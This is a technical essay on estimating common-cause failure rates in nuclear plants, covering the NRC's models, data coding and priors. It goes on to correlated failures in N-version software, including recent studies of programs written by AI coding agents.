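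Records from small groups give little help in choosing between these models. Suppose engineers have observed only pairs of components, and a shared cause makes both fail with probability 0.0005. That record fits both ordinary shocks with μ = 0.002 and p = 0.5 and a beta-factor model with β = 0.05. For a group of eight, the shock model puts the chance of losing all of them at about 8 in a million, while the beta-factor model keeps it at 500 in a million, 64 times as high.

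The NRC considered the binomial model more restrictive than the other multi-parameter models because it assumes that, once a shock has arrived, components fail independently and with equal probability. Shocks are also hard to observe, because one that breaks a single pump looks like an ordinary breakdown and one that breaks nothing may leave no trace. Rausand reports that some analysts count these shocks as common-cause events with one failure or none, and that the practice is controversial.

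### What the ratios take for granted

The beta-factor, Greek letter and alpha-factor models all multiply a component's total failure probability by ratios that describe how failures are shared among components. A plant may have enough records to estimate how often its own pumps fail, but hardly any cases of two failing together. An analyst can therefore estimate the total from the plant's own records and the ratios from data pooled from many plants.

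Borrowing ratios is reasonable only if they are similar from plant to plant. The NRC offered some support for this in 1989, when it observed that estimates of β for widely different types of component did not seem to vary much. But if a plant's pumps fail twice as often, the method doubles its estimate of shared failures, whatever caused the extra ones. This will exaggerate the shared risk if the extra failures all come from one badly installed pump, and probably understate it if they come from a new maintenance contractor who services every pump. The ratios also do not carry over between groups of different sizes, because a γ estimated for three pumps covers a different set of possible shared failures from a γ for four.

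The models also treat the components of a group as interchangeable, so every pair in a group of three has the same chance of failing together. For the auxiliary feedwater pumps in the *Reactor Safety Study*, however, the regulatory staff thought an operator's mistake was much more likely to spread between the two electric pumps than to the steam-driven one. An analyst using a symmetrical model can either put all three pumps in one group, which overstates the link to the steam pump, or group only the electric pumps, which leaves that link out.

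Analysts must therefore judge where a group ends, and that judgment can change the result. In a later report on its standard plant models, the NRC acknowledged that uncertainties in this area could sometimes lead analysts to overestimate the potential for shared failure enough to affect regulatory decisions. It offered revised guidance on defining the groups and on failures that affect more than one reactor at a site.

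Rausand also criticizes how the beta-factor model handles improvements to a plant. Suppose better separation of the two pumps eliminates half of their shared failures, and an analyst lowers β from 0.1 to 0.05 to reflect this. If Q stays at 0.01, the independent part, (1 − β)Q, rises from 0.009 to 0.0095, which wrongly implies that separating the pumps made each more likely to fail on its own. Q should instead fall to 0.0095, with the independent part still at 0.009. Rausand says that analysts can compensate for this but often forget. A variant, the C-factor model, avoids the problem by defining shared failures as a fraction of the independent ones, so that reducing the fraction reduces the total.

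A single ratio also averages over causes that behave very differently. Suppose that 20 of each pump's 100 failures came from contaminated oil, and that 10 of those hit both pumps, which draw on the same tank. The other 80 came from ordinary wear, and only 2 of them hit both. The overall β is still 0.12. But if an engineer finds one pump seized by dirty oil, the chance that the other has also failed is 50 percent, compared with 2.5 percent if the engineer finds a worn bearing. Giving each pump its own oil tank might prevent 10 of the 12 shared failures, but the plant's managers could not learn this from β alone.

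O'Connor and Mosleh address this weakness in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. They describe the standard alpha-factor model as resting on an empirical ratio between independent and shared failures, and extend it so that analysts can treat specific causes. They had reason to keep the alpha-factor framework, since the NRC already maintained a failure database and software for it. However, estimating a ratio for each cause leaves less data for each estimate, and data on shared failures are already scarce.

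### Matching causes to defences

The cause-defence approach starts with the causes of failure and may then derive numerical estimates from them. For each cause that could disable several components, the analyst asks which components it could reach and what design or maintenance measure at the plant would stop it.

The NRC's guide sorts common-cause failures by the kind of link between components. Similar equipment may share a design flaw or an installation error. Even quite different machines may fail together if operators run them from the same written procedure and make a mistake in following it. Equipment in the same area may fail in the same fire or flood. Using different kinds of equipment protects against a design flaw, since a fault specific to electric motors will not stop a steam-driven pump, but a fire can destroy both kinds of pump if they are side by side. Damp and corrosion are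 harder to classify, because in the records the NRC cites they almost always disabled similar components, often after a designer had specified the wrong equipment or someone had failed to reseal it after maintenance.

Maintenance schedules can be a defence too. Suppose a crew services three pumps a month apart and tests each pump a month after its service. A mistake on the first pump will probably be found before the crew can repeat it on the third, and perhaps before the second. The guide lets analysts drop that scenario. It also lets them drop scenarios in which different people work on each component, on the grounds that stress, fatigue and how people read a procedure vary between individuals. That seems generous, since two crews who follow the same faulty instruction will make the same mistake.

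Sometimes a shared failure hardly matters. The guide describes a system with three identical check valves, one in each of two discharge pipes and one in the intake pipe that feeds both. Anything that could fail both discharge valves could also fail the intake valve, and losing the intake valve alone would stop the system. Estimating a beta factor for the discharge valves would add almost nothing, and a plant trying to reduce its risk would do better to look at the intake.

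The approach can only deal with causes that somebody has thought of. The guide's list comes mainly from operating experience, and the guide warns that the list might omit rare events with severe consequences. In one screening step, the analyst drops a room from the analysis if it contains no credible source of, say, extreme heat. At Browns Ferry that source was a worker's candle, and an analyst inspecting the plant a month earlier would have had to imagine it to keep the room in the analysis.

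Engineers also estimate β by scoring a system's defences. In IEC 61508, an analyst answers about 40 yes-or-no questions about defences such as physical separation, different technologies for different channels, staff training, and control of temperature and humidity. Each yes adds to a score, which a table converts into a value of β. The value is between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry out a shutdown, and between 0.5 and 5 percent for the logic units that decide when to shut down.

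This gives a designer something to compare with the cost of another backup. For two sensors that each fail one time in a hundred, moving from the worst β of 10 percent to the best of 1 percent cuts the probability of joint failure from about 0.00108 to about 0.0002. Adding a third sensor would cut that probability by only 7 percent at the original β, but by roughly half once β is 1 percent. The checklist also prevents the kind of claim that General Electric made about its shutdown systems. Even a plant with a perfect score must use a β of 1 percent, so no number of these sensors can bring the calculated probability of total failure below one in 10,000.

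British nuclear engineers use a similar scheme, the Unified Partial Method, which relates β to eight factors, including separation, diversity and safety culture. In 2014, Rowlands and El-Shanawany reported in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* that this was the normal approach for Britain's gas-cooled reactors, though there was new interest in alpha factors. The method gives a plant direct credit for its defences, which the standard alpha-factor model does not, but it keeps Fleming's assumption that a shared cause fails the entire group. The alpha-factor model drops that assumption.

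The scores in these schemes have a weak statistical basis. Rausand points out that the Unified Partial Method assumes β changes linearly with each of its eight factors, which no one has shown, and that the factors are not independent. A plant with a poor safety culture probably has poor procedures as well, so it is hard to tell which causes the failures. Checking the weights would require comparing plants that differ in their defences, and shared failures are so rare that the comparison seldom produces a statistically significant result.

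## Estimating shared-failure rates from a handful of events

To estimate the ratios in these models, the NRC pools reports from all US commercial reactors in a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains. *Some Component Insights from Analyzing NRC's Common-Cause Failure Database* (Rasmuson, Mosleh and Wierman, 2008) reports more than 1,700 shared-failure events from 1980 through 2005. Only about 240 were complete, meaning that all the components failed outright, at nearly the same time and from the same cause. In the others, some components survived, a component was damaged but still worked, the failures came weeks apart, or the cause was uncertain. Analysts have to decide how much of a shared failure to count for each of these events.

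### A cracked pump in Texas

In February 1988 an auxiliary feedwater pump at the South Texas plant failed a performance test because a sleeve on its shaft had split. The sleeve's steel was too hard, which made it prone to corrosion cracking. All four pumps at the site's two reactors had sleeves of the same material, and an inspection of one of the others found similar cracks. The operator sent the NRC an event report.

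The NRC's manual for the database, *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007), includes this case as a worked example. An analyst first decides whether the event belongs in the database. At least two components must have failed or deteriorated, close enough together that the equipment might not have done its job in an accident. One cause and one coupling factor must link them. Failures caused by the breakdown of other equipment, such as a lost power supply that stops two pumps, do not count, since the fault tree usually covers them. For standby equipment, "close enough" means within 1.25 test intervals. Plants test diesel generators monthly, so the NRC suggests a window of 39 days.

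The South Texas event qualified as a common-cause event because a design error had put the same bad steel in every pump. The analyst then gives the event three kinds of score.

| What the analyst scores | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to each component | It failed completely | It could do part of its job | It was slightly degraded, or had a flaw that had already broken another component |
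| Timing (standby equipment) | The second component had no successful test or use between the two failures | It had one success | It had two successes |
| Confidence in a shared cause | The report points to the same cause | There is some evidence of the same underlying cause | A shared cause is speculative |

At South Texas, the timing and shared-cause scores were both 1.0. The broken pump scored 1.0 for damage, and its partner scored 0.1, meaning there was a one-in-ten chance that the cracks would have stopped it in an accident. The probability that both pumps would have failed is 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the probability that only one would have failed is 0.9. Analysts record this as the event's impact vector, [0, 0.9, 0.1], which lists the probabilities that the event disabled zero, one or two components. The event therefore counts as a tenth of a shared failure in the statistics.

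An event with several low scores counts for very little because the scores are multiplied together. In 1990, two pumps at the San Onofre plant in California leaked through worn packing, ten weeks apart. Each pump scored 0.1 for damage, and the event scored 0.5 for shared cause and 0.1 for timing. The product is 0.0005, so 2,000 such events would count as one shared failure.

Multiplying the damage scores also brings back the assumption that components fail independently. In 2000, tests at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania found that 12 of 14 relief valves opened at too high a pressure because corrosion had bonded each valve's disc to its seat. Each affected valve scored 0.1, and multiplying those scores gives a one-in-a-trillion chance that all 12 would have failed in an accident. But the valves had the same design and corrosion, so conditions bad enough to jam one would probably have jammed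 others.

One entry on the coding form can change an event's weight tenfold. The text of the South Texas example describes the event as a lethal shock, which disables every component, but the accompanying form classes the event as non-lethal. Under the NRC's own rule, every component in a lethal shock scores 1.0 for damage. If an analyst applied that rule here, the event would count as one whole shared failure instead of a tenth of one.

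Sometimes the basic facts are unclear in an event report. In the manual's example, two diesel generators failed at the Maine Yankee plant in 1977 because their radiators had plugged. The third generator's radiator was also plugged, but it was unclear whether to count that generator as failed. The analyst gave a 90 percent weight to two failures and 10 percent to three, which makes the impact vector [0, 0, 0.9, 0.1].

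### Borrowing events from groups of another size

Maine Yankee's event involved three generators, but an analyst may need an estimate for a plant with two. To convert it, the analyst imagines removing one of the three at random. If all three had failed, the remaining two would both have failed. If only two had failed, both would remain in one case out of three. With a 0.1 chance that all three failed and a 0.9 chance that only two did, the chance that both remaining generators failed is 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.4. The NRC calls this mapping down, and it requires only the usual assumption that the generators are interchangeable.

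To map the South Texas event up to a plant with three pumps, the analyst has to guess how likely the same flaw would have been to disable a third pump. The NRC uses the binomial failure rate model and gives this hypothetical pump a failure probability ρ (rho). One formula estimates ρ from the event's own impact vector. The NRC at first capped ρ at 0.85, but in its 2003 update it judged that value very conservative and recommended 0.5.

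| Value of ρ | Exactly two of three pumps fail | All three fail | Total shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18, from the formula | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.085 | 0.87 |

An event that counts as a tenth of a shared failure in a group of two pumps counts as between a quarter and almost nine-tenths of one in a group of three. Some increase is reasonable, because a larger group offers more ways for two pumps to fail. But nobody observed a third pump, so the size of the increase depends on the value assumed for ρ.

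*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Schroeder and Smith, 2018) reports that the database held 56 complete failures from 1997 through 2015, including 34 in groups of two, 12 in groups of three and 2 in groups of four. With ρ at 0.5, mapping would have added 27 invented complete failures to the 12 real ones in groups of three. The NRC's method for building industry-wide estimates avoids this by fitting a smooth curve to the share of events that are complete at each group size. However, the curve gives groups of four 10.8 complete failures, although the database holds only 2. The analysts added about 4 more from mapped partial events, then estimated the chance that all four components fail from a total of 14.9 events.

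Ma, Schroeder and Smith thought mapping was a reasonable way to treat scarce data. But it had been in use for nearly 30 years, and they wanted to see it compared with alternatives. They also suspected errors in some of the software's formulas for mapping up.

### Combining the industry's record with new failures

Counting alone fails when a plant has had no shared failures, because it gives an estimate of zero. Analysts therefore use Bayesian updating, which starts with a prior, an estimate from earlier or wider experience, and adds the new evidence to it. In a group of two components, α₂ is the probability that a failure event involves both. Its prior can be treated as a record of imaginary past events, such as 1 shared failure in 39 failure events, which gives a mean of about 0.026. If 100 new failure events include 1 shared failure, the updated mean is (1 + 1) ÷ (39 + 100), or about 0.014.

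The prior that Ma, Schroeder and Smith calculated from the 1997–2015 data is weaker, equivalent to about 0.47 shared failures in 22.9 events, with a mean of 0.0205. The table shows both priors.

| Shared failures among 100 new failure events | Updated mean, prior of 1 in 39 | Updated mean, 1997–2015 prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.020 |

One shared failure doubles the first estimate and triples the second, so both depend heavily on how an event is scored. If the only shared event among the 100 resembled the one at South Texas, the second prior would give an estimate of about 0.005 with the event scored as a tenth of a failure and 0.012 with it scored as a whole one.

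When no shared failures have been observed, the estimated rate depends largely on the prior. In *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, Kelly and Hemphill (1988) tried two fairly weak priors, one worth half an event and the other worth 0.175 of an event. With no events observed, the first gives an estimate nearly three times as high as the second.

The mean of the NRC's published prior for groups of two fell from 0.047 with data for 1980–1995 to 0.041 with data for 1991–2005, and then to 0.026 with data for 1991–2007. The last drop was more than a third, but two more years without a single shared failure would have lowered the mean by only about an eighth, so the NRC probably also changed its method or its treatment of the data. It had not formally published its procedure for building the priors. In 2018, Ma and colleagues inspected the software and found it still using the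 0.041 prior, which is more than 50% higher than the published 0.026.

### Fewer events every year

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of shared failures has dropped steeply.

| Period | All shared-failure events | Per year | Complete failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
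| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 (four years) | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

Rasmuson and colleagues, who saw the earlier part of this decline, took it as a sign that regulation and maintenance programmes were working. That probably explains much of the decline, but a count of reports can also fall because people report less or analysts screen more strictly. The count may also include events that were not failures. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) notes that about a third of the events from 2006 through 2020 involved settings outside their permitted range, which may not have stopped the equipment from working. The NRC leaves these events out when it calculates priors.

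Reactors are safer when they have fewer shared failures, but the failure rates become harder to estimate. The NRC uses a rolling 15-year window of data, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues warn that estimation will become increasingly difficult as the window contains fewer events, and that analysts may need a new method. The next update, planned for 2026, is to replace the 2006–2020 data with data for 2011–2025. It will drop 2006–2010, when the industry had roughly 16 or more shared failures a year, and add 2021–2025, which will contain about 16 in total if the pace of 2017–2020 has continued. As of July 2026, the update was still planned and there were no new estimates.

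### Splitting the data by cause and component

While the data have become scarcer, analysts have also divided them more finely. When a pump fails, inspectors usually know something about why, and the plant's owner may object to a risk estimate that includes causes that played no part. Ma, Zhang and colleagues describe causal alpha factors, which address this objection with a separate ratio for each of five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. The average of the five ratios, weighted by how common each cause is, equals the ordinary ratio.

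Failures with environmental causes are the most likely to spread to other components. Their priors are about two to three times the generic value, while those for faults inside a component are about half of it. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the generic α₂ is 0.011 and the environmental one is 0.035. If heat or debris disables one pump, the chance that the pump beside it is also disabled is therefore about three times the generic estimate.

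Storms and floating debris cause some of the strongest links between failures. At one plant, debris clogged the water intake in high winds in 2003, and grass built up on its trash racks in 2005. Wishart and colleagues calculate that α₂ is 0.219 for extreme environmental stress, about ten times the average. They argue that analysts should leave such events out of the ratio, because the failures are not random, and instead model the storm and work out what it would disable. Their employers, the Electric Power Research Institute and the reactor maker Westinghouse, have an interest in lower estimates of shared failure for ordinary days. But the argument is sound, since a ratio that averages stormy and calm days overstates the risk on calm days and understates it in a storm.

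Wishart and colleagues also doubt that the database can support separate estimates by cause. Analysts can enter only one cause per event, although failures often have several, and the entries conflict. In one event, the shared failure is coded as workers not following a correct procedure, while the two individual failures within it are coded as a bad procedure. Among failures of unknown cause, there are 2 shared events and about 438 independent ones. These counts probably understate how common shared failures are in that group, perhaps because analysts investigate them harder and leave few unexplained.

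About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, and about 5 percent have one above 10,000. The error factor is the ratio of the top of an uncertainty range, usually the 95th percentile, to the median. Wishart and colleagues would treat any estimate with an error factor above 20 as undetermined and ask experts for a value where a model requires one.

Dividing the data by component type has worked better. Priors for pumps and generators are about 40 to 70 percent lower than the generic priors, while those for strainers, the screens that keep debris out of the water supply, are two to three times as high as the generic priors. Ma and colleagues recommend these component-specific priors over causal priors, and in July 2026 they reported no plans for further research on causal priors.

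### Whether the numbers are only opinion

A sceptic could say that these parameters are opinion presented as data. The analyst chooses 0.1 where another might choose 0.5, and decides how an imaginary third pump would have behaved. Much of the estimate then comes from the prior. NRC staff concede much of this. They expect analysts to interpret the same event differently even when using the manual, and they acknowledge that the results could vary widely. They also accept that averaging the rival interpretations of an event, as at Maine Yankee, understates the uncertainty.

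If inspectors trace a failed pump to poor practice at the plant, the NRC recalculates the risk with a higher chance that the neighbouring pumps would have failed too. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) describes repeated arguments about this. Owners have tested the surviving equipment to show that it worked, or compared small parts to show that they differed. The NRC holds that a successful test doesn't reduce the potential for a shared failure, because its concern is the management lapse that let the first pump fail and could have affected the others. That seems too strong to me as a general rule, since a working pump is at least some evidence about how far the lapse had spread. The agency admits that its approach can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

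The best reply to the sceptic is that the judgments concern recorded events, so other people can check them. Two analysts code each event and settle their differences, and someone from outside the laboratory reviews the result. A user who disagrees can change the scores in a copy of the database and recalculate. The NRC also suggests coding the events twice, once treating every doubtful case as independent and once treating it as shared, to see how much the estimate changes. Wishart and colleagues could find the conflicting cause codes because the database keeps both sets of entries.

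Kelly and Hemphill tested the formulas by generating artificial failure records, as sparse as real ones, from probabilities they had chosen, then checking how well each method recovered those probabilities. The beta-factor method sometimes overestimated them by several orders of magnitude. The binomial method did best when shared failures were extremely rare, but could underestimate their probability if the failures did not follow its assumptions.

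Neither kind of check tests whether the scores are right. A second analyst can catch a colleague's misreading of a report, but if both follow the manual, both will give a slightly cracked pump a 0.1. To confirm that figure, someone would have to find out how often such pumps later fail when a plant needs them. The reply to the sceptic is therefore strongest where there are many clear-cut cases. Rasmuson and colleagues counted 308 shared events among motor-driven pumps, 70 of them complete, and no plausible rescoring would make those pumps look independent. The estimated chance of losing all four components in a group of four comes mostly from the fitted curve, so the sceptic's objection is much stronger there.

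### Software, with almost nothing to count

Reactor owners are gradually replacing analogue controls with digital ones. Redundant controllers often run identical programs, so a single hidden defect can stop all of them when certain conditions trigger it. Hardly any such failures have been recorded, which makes their rate hard to estimate. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts a hardware scoring scheme that was a forerunner of the IEC 61508 checklist. An analyst grades eight defences, such as separation, testing and safety culture, from A (poor) to E (ideal). Each grade carries points, and β is the total divided by 51,000. All As give 15,300 points and a β of 0.3, while all Es give 51 points and a β of 0.001. Reliability engineers chose the weights, and these limits match rates of dependent failure reported in the literature.

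For software, Shorthill and colleagues raised the upper limit on β to 0.999 because identical programs may share nearly all their failures. They gave more weight to diversity and to human interaction with the system, and replaced the factor for physical separation with one for the similarity of the programs' inputs. They also let a controller belong to several groups, each with its own β. For example, three controllers might share a maintenance procedure while two of them also share a room.

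In 1988, Kelly and Hemphill explained that the beta factor is attractive when there are no data on shared failures because experts have to supply only one number. But the way analysts combine their grades for the defences can matter as much as the grades themselves. An alternative scheme scores 19 defences between 0 and 1, with higher scores for weaker defences, and multiplies the scores to get β. If 18 defences are nearly worthless and score 0.99 each, and one scores 0.1, β is 0.083, as if one good defence had made up for all the others. Shorthill and colleagues rejected that scheme because it could underestimate shared failures. Their argument is reasonable, but it isn't based on measurements.

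In fiscal year 2024 the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to find out whether operating records could support estimates of shared-failure rates for digital equipment. The work was still under way when Ma, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026. They say a shared-failure ratio may be the right tool when redundant copies of a program fail together, but analysts should draw the link in the fault tree when one digital fault disables several different plant systems. For redundant copies, a reviewer can question an engineer's grades but has almost no recorded failures to compare them with.

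## Why separately built software and AI systems fail together

Redundant controllers that run the same program share all its defects. One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N different programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter outputs the majority answer. Airbus controlled the slats and flaps of its A310 with two such programs, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. The technique relies on the assumption that programmers who don't communicate with each other will make unrelated mistakes.

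### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported an experiment testing whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss them. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and determine whether to launch an interceptor missile.

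To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. They counted a failure if any of the 241 outputs for an input differed from the reference program's.

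The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 percent. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from independent programs with the same failure rates. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level. On each of two inputs, eight programs failed together.

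The published counts also allow a calculation like those in the reactor models. The table shows the results for programs picked at random from the 27.

| Programs picked | Inputs per million on which all of them fail | The same, for independent programs of average reliability | Chance that one more program fails once the others have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 | not applicable |
| 2 | 13 | 0.5 | 1.8% |
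| 3 | 1.1 | 0.0003 | 8.5% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.0000002 | 8.5% |

A program normally fails on 0.07 percent of inputs. If one other program has failed on the same input, the failure rate is 1.8 percent, and if two others have failed, it is 8.5 percent. In the multiple Greek letter model, β would be 0.018 and γ would be 0.085. That β is low compared with reactor hardware, but it still means that two programs fail together about 26 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

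The programmers made mistakes on the same parts of the problem. For instance, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, the first did too. Attending the same university did not explain the shared failures, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

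Programs that contain the same mistake can still rarely fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. That fault made programs fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson later found that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could also make them fail on the same inputs. Counting identical mistakes is therefore a poor way to estimate how often programs will fail together.

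### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped to invent N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about 1990. The critics said the experiment was a casual classroom exercise, with a small problem, too little testing and no disciplined development method, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own experiment, with six programs in six languages, only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 removed before acceptance.

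Knight and Leveson replied that their critics had counted faults but had not published a test of whether failures coincided. The classroom programs were also more reliable than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments that had reported failure rates. In one of those experiments, individual programs failed on 27 percent of inputs and groups of three failed on 20 percent, though its designers may have chosen difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson thought the critics' later method would make programs more alike. Its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, while Knight and Leveson's said only what the program had to do.

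The critics' best evidence came from a NASA project in which one of them, John Kelly, took part. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) compared the failure rates of single programs and groups of programs. According to Knight and Leveson, the project ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also found that failures were not independent.

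A critic of Knight and Leveson pointed out that a voter gives a wrong answer only if a majority of programs make the same error. If two of three programs fail in different ways, the voter finds no majority and can report a fault. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no output has also failed. That is true of a missile interceptor, but the Gothenburg signals turned red when their two programs disagreed, and a stopped train is usually safe. The objection therefore deserves more weight than Knight and Leveson gave it, because the value of redundancy depends partly on whether a safe default exists.

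Voting still reduced failures in the experiment. Groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for single programs. Three independent programs with the same average reliability would have failed on about 1.5. An engineer who assumed independence would have correctly expected an improvement but underestimated the groups' failure rate by a factor of more than 20.

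That error matters most when systems must be extremely reliable. American aviation regulators interpret "extremely improbable" as no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at such levels, because testers would have to observe enough joint failures to estimate their rate, and a system that met the target would almost never produce one.

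### When some inputs are hard for everyone

The programmers in Virginia and California worked separately, yet their programs failed together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) provides a model that explains this. The model covers every program that teams might write from a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that would fail on it.

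Suppose two teams each produce one program, with no contact. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and because the teams work separately, both fail with probability θ(x)². To find how often both fail in use, take the average over all the inputs that the programs will meet:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so in this model two programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly as often only if all inputs are equally hard.

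For example, suppose that 99 inputs in 100 are easy and no program fails on them, while a tenth of all programs fail on the remaining hard one. A single program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.001² of inputs, or one in a million. But both programs face the same hard inputs, so the true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, a hundred times higher. The formula gives the same result, with a variance of 0.000099 plus a squared average of 0.000001. If one program is known to have failed, the input must have been hard, so the chance that the other has failed too rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

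The teams in this example really are isolated, so their programs fail independently on any one input. The dependence comes from the input the programs share, so isolating the teams more strictly would not reduce it.

A third program in the example would reduce the rate of total failure to one in 100,000, and each further program would divide it by ten again. The hard inputs act like the ordinary shocks in the binomial failure rate model. An input on which every possible program fails would act like a lethal shock, and adding programs could not reduce the rate of total failure below the rate at which such inputs occur. Knight and Leveson saw no input on which more than eight of the 27 programs failed. However, they recorded a failure only when a program disagreed with the reference, so they could not have detected a fault shared by the reference and all the programs. They thought such a fault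 very unlikely, and noted that it would only strengthen their conclusion.

### Choosing methods that find different things hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programs come from one pool. Littlewood and Miller extended the analysis to programs that teams produce by deliberately different methods, each with its own hard inputs. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of an input under methods A and B, the formula becomes:

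P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Programs built by different methods can therefore fail together less often than independent programs would, which programs from a single pool cannot. In the example, if method B's hard inputs were a different 1 percent from method A's, the two programs would never fail together. If the methods shared half of their hard inputs, the joint failure rate would be 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 50 in a million, which is half the single-pool rate and 50 times the independent rate.

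An engineer can't tell from the formula which methods will make different inputs hard. Using another programming language or another company may change how a program looks without changing which inputs are hard for it. AI models have made this easier to test, because a researcher can now produce dozens of programs in an afternoon and vary the language, the model and the company that made the model.

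### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, models that can write, run and correct code by themselves. They combined 23 models with five agent products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million inputs.

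Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected under independence. This is lower than the tenfold excess of 1986, but it does not show that the agents' programs were less alike, because one very poor program raised the expected number. That program failed on 10,469 inputs, and its chance coincidences with the others account for about three-quarters of the 115. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, against 2.7 expected.

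The same 419 inputs seem to account for most of the joint failures. The results for groups of three fit almost exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on all of those inputs. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs failed because they took a shortcut and calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger when the points are nearly in a line. Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one, the most common, looks like a mistake about geometry.

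Switching to another company's agent helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, 65 percent of same-agent pairs and 55 percent of different-agent pairs had identical failures. Ron and colleagues note that the models' training data and ancestry overlap, a coupling factor that the students lacked.

They nevertheless conclude that voting works, because groups of three failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. Much of that gain comes from outvoting the one bad program. Without it, single programs would average about 173 failures, and voting would reduce that by roughly a quarter. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and it would have made the results worse if most of the agents had taken the geometric shortcut. None of the 11 admitted programs from Codex failed, so picking a good supplier would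 have beaten voting here, but a buyer would have had to know in advance which supplier to pick.

This study used a single specification, with one program from each combination. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range, with 224 programming problems, 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They left out problems that nearly every program solved or failed, and discarded programs that could not pass three basic tests. Most of their models were small or well behind the best of 2026, so the results may not apply to newer models.

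Their measure compares the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 4 of 20 tests and another fails 5, they would share an average of 4 × 5 ÷ 20 = 1 failure by chance. If they share three, the excess is two, or about 2.5 standard deviations. Across all pairs on ordinary tests, the average excess was 2.04 standard deviations, and about 66 percent of pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance.

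On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the average rose to 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues take this to mean that failures overlap more on difficult inputs. But part of the rise is an artefact of having about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, because the highest possible score grows with the number of tests, from 3 with ten tests to about 4.4 with twenty. The share of pairs with a significant overlap rose more modestly, to 72 percent.

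The voting results are easier to interpret. A single program was fully correct 88 percent of the time on average, and groups of five that voted were correct 91 percent of the time. This gain is 44 percent of what independent failures would have brought, which implies that groups of five independent programs would have reached roughly 95 percent.

| Group of programs | Correct, groups of three | Share of the independent gain | Correct, groups of five | Share of the independent gain |
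|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 90% | 0.43 | 91% | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 92% | 0.27 | 94% | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 90% | 0.44 | 91% | 0.44 |

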